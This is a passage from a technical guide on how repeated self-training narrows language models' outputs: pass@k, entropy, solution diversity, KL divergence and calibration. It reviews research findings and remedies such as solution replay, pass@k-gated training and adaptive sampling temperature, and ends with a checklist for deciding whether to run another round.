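| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

They also tried filtering by the model's own perplexity, for one round with the smaller model. The model generated three times as much text, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without a filter. At best, filtering brought the score back to the base model's, and all three filters gave slightly worse perplexity on the original data than no filter.

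Training settings alone don't explain the decline. When trained with the same settings on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's pretraining corpora, the smaller model improved and the larger one's average score barely changed. GPT-4o, as judge, also rated the generated text worse training material than the original, and the gap grew over the rounds. Text that the 7B model generated without being given an opening won 11% of comparisons in the first round and 1% in the third.

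Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between benchmark scores and the variety of the generated text, and conclude that the text's quality was the main problem. They measured variety by the average similarity between texts, which could easily miss the loss of rare material. They call the result collapse, but the term fits only in the sense that performance got worse. The decline was slow, at 0.9 to 2.2 points over three rounds, and had not levelled off by the third.

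## Measuring how far a model has sharpened

A benchmark score can rise while a model stops solving some problems altogether or becomes highly confident in wrong answers. Anyone running a self-training loop therefore needs to take several measurements after each round, using the same prompts and sampling settings, and should keep a copy of the base model for comparison.

### Accuracy and pass@k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 65% of its tries, as in the five-response example, and the second on 5%. After several rounds of training, the model always solves the first and never solves the second.

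| Measure | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the first problem | 0.65 | 1 |
| Pass rate on the second problem | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pass@1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Pass@2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pass@3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Pass@16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Chance that four tries all succeed | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Pass@1 rises from 0.35 to 0.50 after training. But extra tries no longer help the trained model, so the base model overtakes it at three tries and is far ahead at 16.

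The trained model's pass@1 can also be compared with the base model's majority-vote score. If the base model's most common answer is right on the first problem and wrong on the second, a vote over many samples scores 50%. The trained model's pass@1 is also 50%, so training may only have made the base model's most common answers more frequent. That would not explain a pass@1 above the base model's majority-vote score.

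Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared 14 open base models with the versions that developers released after further training, on three benchmarks that require several steps of tool use. Each model attempted every task up to 128 times. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model solved 87.6% of the tasks on some attempts but not others. After further training, that share fell to 30.0%. The share of tasks that the model always solved rose from zero to 26.0%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%.

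To summarise such changes in one number, Oh and colleagues first measure how much a model gains from repeated tries:

S(K) = average over k = 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S minus the trained model's. In the two-problem example, it is 0.21 at K = 16. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

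A positive tax doesn't always mean that the model has lost anything. If training raised the pass rate on every problem from 0.50 to 0.99, the new model would be better at every k, but the tax at K = 16 would still be about 0.07, because repeated attempts help the new model less. Plotting the full pass@k curves, along with the shares of problems that the model always, sometimes and never solves, avoids this confusion. The comparison is also weak evidence about self-training in particular, since the developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models.

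Pass@k can mislead in other ways. A problem can look unsolvable when it is only hard, since even 128 failures in a row are consistent with a pass rate of about 2%. Guessing also raises the score when k is large. On a question with five options, 16 random guesses include the right one 97% of the time.

Some gains in accuracy come from formatting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted a response as correct if any of the answers it placed in a box was right. This rule raised the base model's scores on all four of their mathematics benchmarks, so a stricter rule would have credited training with improvements that were partly a matter of presentation. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.)

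### Entropy per token

Many developers track the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is easy to record during training. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, explain why a fall in entropy is ambiguous. For whole responses to a problem with pass rate P, they split entropy into three parts:

H = H(right or wrong) + P · H(right responses) + (1 − P) · H(wrong responses)

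In the five-response example, the parts are 0.65, 0.56 and 0.21 nats, for a total of 1.42. An ideal exact check lowers the total to 0.86. It removes the uncertainty about whether a response is right and the variety among wrong responses, but keeps all the variety among right ones.

Averaging entropy over tokens can also hide the loss of whole methods, because a model may choose its method in one or two tokens and then write hundreds more. Suppose the first token selects one of three equally likely methods, and each of the next 299 tokens has an entropy of 0.20 nats. The first token has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so the average over all 300 is 0.203 nats per token. If training eliminates two of the methods, the average falls only to 0.199. If the wording also becomes slightly more varied, at 0.21 nats per token, the average rises to 0.209 even though only one method is left.

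Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model once with each of six reinforcement learning methods. Entropy did not predict accuracy. One method drove token entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on a set of competition problems. Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models, so high entropy may partly reflect failure. Correct strategies became less varied in every trained model for which the researchers could measure this.

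Measuring entropy over whole responses avoids the averaging problem. However, wrong responses vastly outnumber right ones, so a high value may reflect many different wrong responses, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also calculates entropy over final answers, which ignores differences in wording. This detects the kind of sharpening that majority voting causes well, but it cannot detect the loss of different ways of reaching the same answer.

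### Counting distinct solutions

Counting solutions requires deciding when two of them are really different. Counting distinct phrases can treat a rewording as a new method, and using another language model as a judge adds cost and its own errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks whether each response is correct and identifies which solution it gives. The tasks include colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, solving algebra problems, writing short Python functions and planning meals.

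Their main measure is the chance that two correct responses give different solutions:

D = 1 − Σ q²

where q runs over the shares of the different solutions among correct responses. It is zero if the model always gives the same solution and 0.5 if it divides its correct responses equally between two.

The number of distinct correct solutions in a batch rises with accuracy as well as variety. A model that is right 10% of the time, split evenly between two solutions, produces an average of 0.67 distinct correct solutions in eight tries. A model that is always right, but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second 10% of the time, averages 1.57, even though its D is only 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the first model.

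d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three reinforcement learning methods on each of the five kinds of task. D fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The starkest change was in Python, where the model initially solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number was as low as 22.

The Python result depends on an unusual definition of a solution. The model had to write a function that returns a divisor for each of four numbers, and two functions counted as different if they returned different divisors. The fall therefore shows that the model's programs behaved more alike, not necessarily that the model lost programming techniques. When the researchers tried broader definitions of a solution, the Python results changed more than those for other tasks. D also includes only prompts with at least two correct responses,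 so training can change which prompts enter the average.

Seven models from major developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99.1% of the questions in the first three difficulty levels correctly, but their average D was only 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a D of 0.57 but solved only 27.3% of its prompts. More sampling did not help much. In 512 tries at each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four of the several hundred possible solutions. Without the corresponding base models, we can't tell how much of this narrowness came from training after the base model.

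These results concern reinforcement learning, and a loop that filters and retrains might lose solutions more slowly. (d'Aliberti and colleagues also propose a remedy, replaying one stored example of each solution.)

### KL divergence from the base model

The KL divergence from the base model does not show whether training helped. In the two-problem example, always solving the first problem requires a divergence of at least ln(1/0.65), or 0.43 nats. Never solving the second problem requires only ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, because the model stops giving responses that were already rare. Always solving the second problem would require ln 20, or 3.0 nats. A developer who chose between these last two models by taking the smaller divergence would pick the one that can no longer solve the second problem.

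Swapping the two distributions reveals such losses, because the divergence is then very large if the trained model has ruled out something the base model sometimes wrote. One can estimate this divergence by sampling responses from the base model and comparing the probabilities the two models give them.

A related check, which needs no new samples, is to save the base model's rare correct solutions and record their likelihood under each new model. A lower likelihood for one text may only mean that the new model tends to word the solution differently, so scoring several versions of each solution would be more reliable.

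### Performance on unfamiliar problems

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) tested whether gains from self-training carry over to other problems. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on commonsense questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The first round used solutions from the training data. In each later round, the model wrote 50 responses to every problem, an answer check separated right from wrong, and training continued from the previous model. They compared fine-tuning on right responses, DPO on pairs of right and wrong responses, and alternating between the two.

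Accuracy generally rose and then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On school mathematics, fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 12.3 points over the first-round model, to 53.9%. Alternating the two methods raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 11.0 points, to 72.8%.

Wu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B more closely and found that its responses became less varied over the rounds with all three methods. This was true whether they counted distinct word sequences, compared meanings or, for school mathematics, counted distinct equations. It was also true of both right and wrong responses. A drop in distinct word sequences might only mean more consistent phrasing, but fewer distinct equations suggest that the model was also using fewer ways to solve the problems.

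Wu and colleagues then used algebra problems at five levels of difficulty to test the models trained on school mathematics. Fine-tuning and the alternating method both lowered accuracy on these problems. DPO raised it, but the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened, and they concluded that the gains came at the expense of performance on harder problems.

A wider gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse at the hard ones. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.80 even though the model had improved on both. Anyone monitoring a self-training loop should therefore record accuracy separately for each level.

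### Calibration across rounds

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups answers by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If the trained model in the two-problem example never varies its answer to either problem, its confidence is 1 on both and its accuracy is 0.5, so its ECE is 0.5.

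A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If a model is right on half its answers and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

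In the unfiltered loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, ECE rose by only 0.015 over five rounds, partly because the base model was already so overconfident that its confidence had little room to rise. They therefore calibrated the base model with a suitable temperature and applied the same temperature to the later models. With this adjustment, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.049 after five rounds. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence.

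Raw ECE can also make a harmful change look good. Replacing half of each round's generated answers with reference answers lowered ECE by 0.072, but measured from the calibrated start, the model had become badly underconfident, by 0.190. Keeping the half of the answers in which the model was most confident left it overconfident by 0.046, whereas keeping a random half left it almost calibrated, though the confidence filter was run only once.

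Changing the temperature can correct much of this error, even without labelled answers. In each round, Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated base model. For all but one of the training variants, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE they got by fitting the temperature to labelled answers. But changing the temperature does not generally fix a model that has become worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

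Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that models grew more overconfident as they repeatedly revised their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Expected calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, and answers given with high confidence became less accurate. Most of the experiments used prompting without retraining, so they are only indirect evidence about self-training. Recalibrating once after the last round gave the lowest error in the detailed results, although the researchers write in the abstract that recalibrating every round works best.

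*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration after three rounds of STaR on competition mathematics. Its measure of confidence was the probability each model gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: STaR | Accuracy: EpiCaR | ECE: base | ECE: STaR | ECE: EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
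| Llama 3 3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 14.4% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 42.3% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 49.8% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Yeom and colleagues argue that STaR damages calibration because the model trains only on right answers. The largest change fits this account, since ECE almost tripled for Qwen3 4B while accuracy rose, the same trade-off as in the two-answer voting example. But ECE fell slightly for three of the six models. Qwen3 4B's confidence also became better at ranking its answers, with AUROC rising from 0.676 to 0.765, even though the confidence levels themselves became less accurate.

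Their proposed fix, EpiCaR, still trains the model on its correct solutions, but also trains it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each of its solutions, right or wrong, is correct. This gave a higher AUROC than STaR for all six models and a lower ECE for the four largest, but a higher ECE for the two smallest. Llama 3 3B's low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration, because the model was right only 8.6% of the time, and always answering "no" with complete confidence would have given an ECE of 0.086.

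EpiCaR also improved ranking more reliably than absolute calibration on school mathematics, which was not in the training data. For Qwen3 8B, EpiCaR had a better AUROC than STaR (0.722 versus 0.678) but a worse ECE (0.364 versus 0.215). Ranking alone can still be useful. When Yeom and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, an 8-billion-parameter EpiCaR model needed 10 samples to match the accuracy STaR reached with 30.

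ECE values from different papers are hard to compare because researchers measure confidence differently. Sumit and colleagues used the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, while others use the share of samples that agree. Within one loop, choosing a method before the first round and keeping it is best.

### Lost ability or lost variety?

If pass@k falls, the trained model has become less likely to solve some problems within k tries. It may have lost the ability to solve them, or it may still have the ability but rarely sample the right approach. Researchers also disagree about whether gains reflect new abilities. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard reinforcement learning with an answer check mostly makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not extend what the base model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)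 proposes testing whether training has added something new by checking whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, given the same large number of tries.

Several results support the sharpening explanation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 samples and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The experimenters cancelled a longer training run as a result, but acknowledged that 30 problems is a small test and that a different method might do better.

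Wu and colleagues found the same in self-training loops. They collected the problems that Mistral 7B had learned to solve in later rounds, and the first-round model solved nearly all of them within 64 tries. This evidence is weak for the commonsense test, where guessing is easy, but more convincing for mathematics and programming.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that training can reduce the number of problems a model can solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its data and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

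They explain this with the derivative of pass@k. For a problem with pass rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

At k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the probability that a single sample is right, is 256 when p is zero and practically zero when p is 1/8. If one of a problem's eight training samples is right, pass@256 on that problem probably has little left to gain, but further updates on it can still narrow the model's distribution. To test this, researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

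The restricted experiment is good evidence that training does not have to reduce pass@k, as is the rise in pass@5 after one round of simple self-distillation on code. The experiment is weaker evidence of new ability. Every sample in it was wrong, so the updates could only push the model away from wrong responses, which may have raised the probability of solutions it already knew but rarely produced. Some problems will also seem to become solvable or unsolvable by luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 tries in a row.

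The two sides are partly measuring different things. A model can start solving some problems and stop solving others in the same run, and the total pass@k shows only the net change. Even the sharpening results don't rule out some learning, since *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

One can find out what a particular loop has lost by sampling the trained model many more times, including at higher temperatures, on the problems that only the base model solves. Comparing both models at one low temperature may exaggerate the loss, because repeated sampling often works best at a higher temperature. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising the temperature could produce more solutions but sometimes lowered accuracy. If correct solutions reappear, the model has kept the ability but become less likely to use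 it. If they don't, they may still be too rare to find by sampling. Computing the trained model's likelihoods for the base model's saved solutions can help show whether any probability remains.

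## Preserving several correct answers

Developers can change a self-training loop so that the model keeps several ways of reaching a correct answer. Which change helps depends on what is narrowing the distribution, and most changes require extra sampling or somewhat reduce accuracy on a single attempt.

### When easy problems dominate

A cap on accepted solutions, such as the ten per problem in ReST-EM, stops easy problems from filling the training set but doesn't add solutions for hard ones. Collecting ten correct solutions takes about 11 attempts at a pass rate of 90% and about 200 at 5%. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling in stages to close this gap, with 2 attempts per problem at first, then 10 for harder problems and 100 for the hardest, but fine-tuning directly on the resulting solutions gave only marginal gains. A higher sampling temperature can also help. In *Strategically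 Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), a temperature of 1.5 consistently increased the number of problems the model solved at least once, without severely damaging its answers.

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, compared extra unaided attempts with attempts guided by hints. They use "tail narrowing" to mean the loss of rare material. Their models' solutions came disproportionately from easier problems and were shorter and more predictable than the human ones. The researchers trained for four rounds, using human solutions in the first, and restarted from the pretrained model each time. Whenever a model got fewer than half of its eight attempts at a problem right, it tried again, either unaided or with one of four kinds of help. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy averaged over three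 mathematics tests.

| Further attempts at hard problems | Total samples | Training problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64, unaided | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128, unaided | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| With the final answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| With a full human solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| With a stronger model's feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
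| With the first steps of a human solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Solving more training problems did not always produce a better model. Of the four kinds of help, giving the model only the first steps of a solution, and adding more after each failure, led to the fewest solved problems but the best accuracy. This is likely because the model still had to finish the reasoning itself, whereas it tended to skip steps when it saw a full solution. The hints also add information from people or a stronger model, so they do more than make sampling more efficient. A loop that has only an answer key can use only the first of the four kinds.

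Chen and colleagues traced falling pass@k to continued training on problems the model could already solve, so they propose to stop training on those problems. Their method weights each problem by the derivative of pass@k with respect to the model's pass rate p, which is k(1 − p)^(k−1). Since p is unknown, they average this derivative over the posterior for p, given a uniform prior and the number of correct answers in n attempts. In their main experiments, where k = 16 and n = 8, the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no correct answers, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. The model does not train on problems with four or more, because their weights fall below the cut-off.

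On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, this gate kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5% and raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%. Without the gate, the same reinforcement learning method raised pass@1 to 38.2%, but pass@256 fell to 74.6%. Across four benchmarks, the gated model's pass@1 was 0.9 to 2.5 points below the best ungated method's.

A loop that only imitates accepted answers can copy just part of this. The gate gives most weight to problems on which every attempt failed. Reinforcement learning can push the model away from its wrong answers on these problems, but filtered training has no accepted answers to imitate. It could still leave out problems that the model usually solves and train on more of those it solves occasionally.

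### When rare correct solutions disappear

An ideal exact check preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses, but policy gradients favour the more likely ones, and small samples can eliminate the rarest. To counter this, Lochab and colleagues propose aiming for equal probability across all correct responses. In the five-response example, A, B and C would each get one third.

| Response | Final answer | Base model | Ideal exact check | Equal shares |
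|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.333 |
| B | right | 0.20 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| C | right | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.333 |
| D | wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| E | wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

For each prompt, their method maximises

ln Z − λ·KL(u ‖ q)

Z is again the pass rate, q is the model's distribution among correct responses, u gives each of them an equal share, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Both terms reach their maximum of zero only when the shares are equal, so the optimum is the same for any positive λ. Training gives each correct response y a weight of (1 − λ)·q(y) + λ·u(y). With λ = 0.5, C's weight in the first step rises from 0.077 to 0.205.

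One of Lochab and colleagues' two arguments for this target is robustness. If some change makes one correct response unusable and we don't know which, equal shares leave at least two thirds of the probability on working responses. After an ideal exact check, losing A would leave only 0.385 on working responses.

They also argue that equal shares maximise the expected reward plus a small entropy bonus, weighted by τ. This is only approximately true, because the maximum gives each response a probability proportional to e^(R/τ), where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With τ = 0.1, each correct response is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, but a language model can write far more than 22,000 wrong responses for every correct one, so the wrong ones can together get most of the probability. This may be why an entropy bonus over all responses gave smaller and less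 consistent gains in their experiments.

The theory behind the penalty concerns strategies, but the training formula defines rarity by the probability of each sampled text. A long or oddly worded version of a common solution therefore also counts as rare.

The penalty was tested on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, it gave a distilled 7-billion-parameter model a pass@64 of 80.0%, compared with 70.0% under GRPO, and gave Qwen2.5-7B 56.7%, compared with 43.3%. The contest has only 30 problems, so these are gains of three and four problems. Another method, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward signal, did at least as well on both models. The averages over all five benchmarks are more convincing, with pass@64 higher by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Average pass@1 was 2.0 points lower for the smallest model and almost unchanged for the other two.

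A penalty can only help a solution that appears in the latest samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store the first correct example of each solution, up to 16 per prompt, and keep training on them. Every stored solution gets equal weight, however often the model finds it, so this method also pushes the solutions toward equal shares. In the example, a batch of 16 samples from the base model has a 56% chance of including C. Once C is stored, the loop keeps training on it even if later samples miss it.

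Adding replay to a variant of GRPO raised a half-billion-parameter model's pass@8 by an average of about 34 percentage points across the five kinds of task in ModeBench. It also made the model's correct answers more varied. This replay weighted the model's past solutions equally. Replaying them in proportion to how often the model found them gave about the same overall accuracy but less variety, so the accuracy came from practising past successes and the variety from weighting them equally.

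A KL penalty toward the starting model also preserved variety, but it reduced accuracy on average. The penalty did better than replay on the Python and meal-planning tasks, where the starting model's answers were already varied. Replay needs extra training updates but no extra samples. It also needs a program that can distinguish between solutions, and most real tasks lack the kind that ModeBench includes. The largest model in the replay experiments had 3 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

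### Whether equal shares are desirable

If every sample is correct, pass@k on that problem is 1 whether the model uses one solution or three. Any benefit from variety must therefore appear elsewhere, for example when a user wants a choice or when a method fails on a related problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a case like this. After the model had given eight answers to a task, they removed an option, such as a colour in graph colouring or an ingredient in a meal plan. The models trained with replay were more likely to have already given an answer that still worked.

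Equal shares are harder to justify when some correct answers are better than others. A program can pass every test and still be slow or hard to read, and d'Aliberti and colleagues note that a valid solution may be risky or costly. Equal shares also make the filter's mistakes matter more. If C's reasoning were wrong, C would still get a third of the probability, far more than an ideal exact check would give it. The shares also depend on how solutions are counted. If five wordings of A count as five solutions, A gets five sevenths of the probability.

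A developer who can rate quality could make each correct answer's share proportional to e^s, where s is its score. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, the shares would be 51%, 31% and 19%. These target shares must stay fixed across rounds, because multiplying the latest model's shares by e^s each time would compound the preference. Without such ratings, the base model's own odds may be a better default than equal shares, since they reflect how often people use each method. A small minimum share for each checked solution would protect C without making it as common as A.

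### When one preference takes over

A filter based on a single rating eventually concentrates the model on whatever gets the highest score. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop that alternates at random between two conflicting ratings, r₁ and r₂. Each selection uses r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. When the model generates many outputs for each selection, an ideal round gives

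p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [q·e^r₁(x)/E[e^r₁] + (1 − q)·e^r₂(x)/E[e^r₂]]

where both averages run over the current model's outputs. If outputs that score well on r₁ become rare, E[e^r₁] falls, and the formula boosts the remaining ones more strongly. Suppose there are two outputs, each with a score of 3 on one rating and 0 on the other, and q is one half. An output that starts with 5% of the probability rises to 26%, 45% and 49% over three rounds. Filtering by the average of the two ratings would not do this. Both outputs would score 1.5, so the rare one would stay at 5%.

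Their theorem assumes that the outputs near the top of each rating form two separate groups, that the base model gives both groups some probability, and that everything outside them shrinks in every round. The first group's share then eventually stays between

(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ limit how much each rating helps the other's group, and the result requires q to be between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂. If q is 0.5 and both κ₁ and κ₂ are 0.06, the share settles between 47% and 53%. If both are 0.45, the range is 9% to 91%, which guarantees little. The paper describes the result as a fair bargain between the two preferences, but this means only that each group's share approaches the rate at which the loop uses that group's rating.

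The theorem does not guarantee that every good output survives. Each rating's group still narrows toward its highest-scoring outputs, and outputs that score highest on neither rating disappear. If A scored highest on one rating and B on the other, C would disappear even though it is correct. The theorem also does not consider whether outputs are correct, so a developer would still need to check that separately.

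In experiments on CIFAR-10, an image generator trained with one preferred class ended with a class entropy of 0.03 nats, compared with 1.10 for two equally weighted preferences and 1.69 for five. When the loop used one of two preferences 30% of the time, entropy was 0.04. A 30–70 split between two classes would have given 0.61, so the less frequently used preference had almost no influence, contrary to what the idealized theory predicts. In a simpler simulation, the model also settled on a single compromise when the two preferences were too similar. Alternating between preferences seems most useful when they clearly differ and get similar weight.

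### When variety falls over the rounds

Settings that suit the first round may not suit later ones. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, adjust the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold before each round. They try several settings on 600 training problems and choose those with the highest average of

min(c/n*, 1) · c/n

where n is the number of responses that the filter accepts for a problem, c is the number of distinct correct ones among them, and n* is the number wanted. With n* = 8, accepting two responses that are both correct scores 0.25, and so does accepting 64 of which 16 are correct. Accepting ten of which eight are correct scores 0.8.

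The method set the temperature to 0.5 for the first round, when correct answers were scarce, and mostly to 1.1 from the fifth round on. If the effects of temperature multiplied as in the ideal case, the overall temperature would fall to 0.36 after four rounds and rise to 0.47 after nine, so the later rounds would partly undo the earlier sharpening.

After nine rounds on competition mathematics, Mistral 7B trained with B-STaR had a pass@1 of 27.8% and a pass@32 of 67.2%, compared with 23.2% and 62.6% for the same loop with fixed settings. B-STaR also beat the best fixed settings the researchers found in a search. The gain was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, whose pass@1 rose from 27.8% to 29.2%. For mathematics, the method needs a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning.

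For loops without right answers, Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, filters by the variety of the text itself. For a document of n words, the score is

n · log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_n)

where Λ_i is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not appeared earlier. Repetitive text contains long repeated phrases and so gets a low score. In each of six rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 80 documents and trained on the 40 with the highest scores. The final model's documents had 42% more distinct three-word phrases than those from a loop that chose at random, and 19% less repetition.

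Choosing documents by the model's own uncertainty gave no significant benefit on these measures. After one round, nearly all documents had similar uncertainty, so there was little basis for ranking them. Even the better filter only slowed the decline. The documents it selected before the first round averaged 3.98 bits per word, while the final model's output averaged 1.43. Accuracy on a test of commonsense reasoning fell equally with every filter. The score also ignores similarity between documents, so 40 copies of one varied text would pass. It can help reduce repetitive writing, but it doesn't measure whether a model can still solve a problem in several ways.

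Stopping early takes less compute than any of these methods. Chen and colleagues found that stopping reinforcement learning after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. Success on the training problems is a poor guide to when to stop. In a standard run, it continued to rise after the fifth pass, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on separate validation problems stayed at about 72%.

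### Running one round and deciding whether to continue

Before the first round, a developer should set aside several hundred test problems, save the base model, and save a collection of its rare correct solutions. After each round:

1. Sample the base model and the new model on the test problems with the same settings. Record pass@1, pass@k, and the shares of problems that each model always, sometimes and never solves. Set k to at least the number of samples per training problem, since the next round depends on finding correct answers within that number.
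2. Count the accepted solutions for each training problem, the problems that the model solved for the first time, and those it has stopped solving.
3. Measure how often two correct responses use different solutions.
4. Compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.
5. Compute the new model's likelihood for the saved solutions.
6. Read a random sample of accepted responses to look for bad reasoning and exploits.

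The table matches warning signs with changes to try. The pairings are inferences from separate experiments, so it is safest to return to the last good checkpoint and then make one change at a time.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most accepted solutions come from problems the model nearly always solves | Easy problems dominate | Cap them or leave them out, and sample hard problems more |
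| Pass@1 is steady but pass@k falls | The model is losing rare solutions | Replay stored solutions, or restart from the base model |
| Correct responses become alike although each problem has many samples | Low temperature or amplification by policy gradients | Raise the temperature, or weight distinct solutions more equally |
| The filter accepts more responses but accuracy does not improve | A biased filter | Correct the filter, add an independent check, or mix in human data |
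| Confidence rises faster than accuracy | The model's own votes or likelihoods are the filter | Use outside checks, and recalibrate |
| Documents repeat phrases | Degenerating text | Filter for varied text, and replace some generated text with human text |

With a reliable exact check and a fixed set of problems, one round is a sensible default. Another is worth running if the last one raised pass@1 on the test problems by more than chance would, or if the model solved a useful number of training problems it had not solved before. With 500 test problems, one attempt at each and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance differences can be large. Several attempts per problem reduce the standard error, and comparing the models from before and after the round on each problem makes small changes easier to detect.

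If two rounds in a row bring no clear gain, the developer should stop and keep the earliest of the models that score about equally well, because the later ones have had more rounds in which their range of answers could narrow. If pass@1 is still rising while pass@k falls, whether to continue depends on how people will use the model. For a product that gives one answer, the extra accuracy may justify the lower pass@k. If the model will make many attempts at each problem, or generate data for further rounds, the developer should stop before pass@k falls below the base model's.
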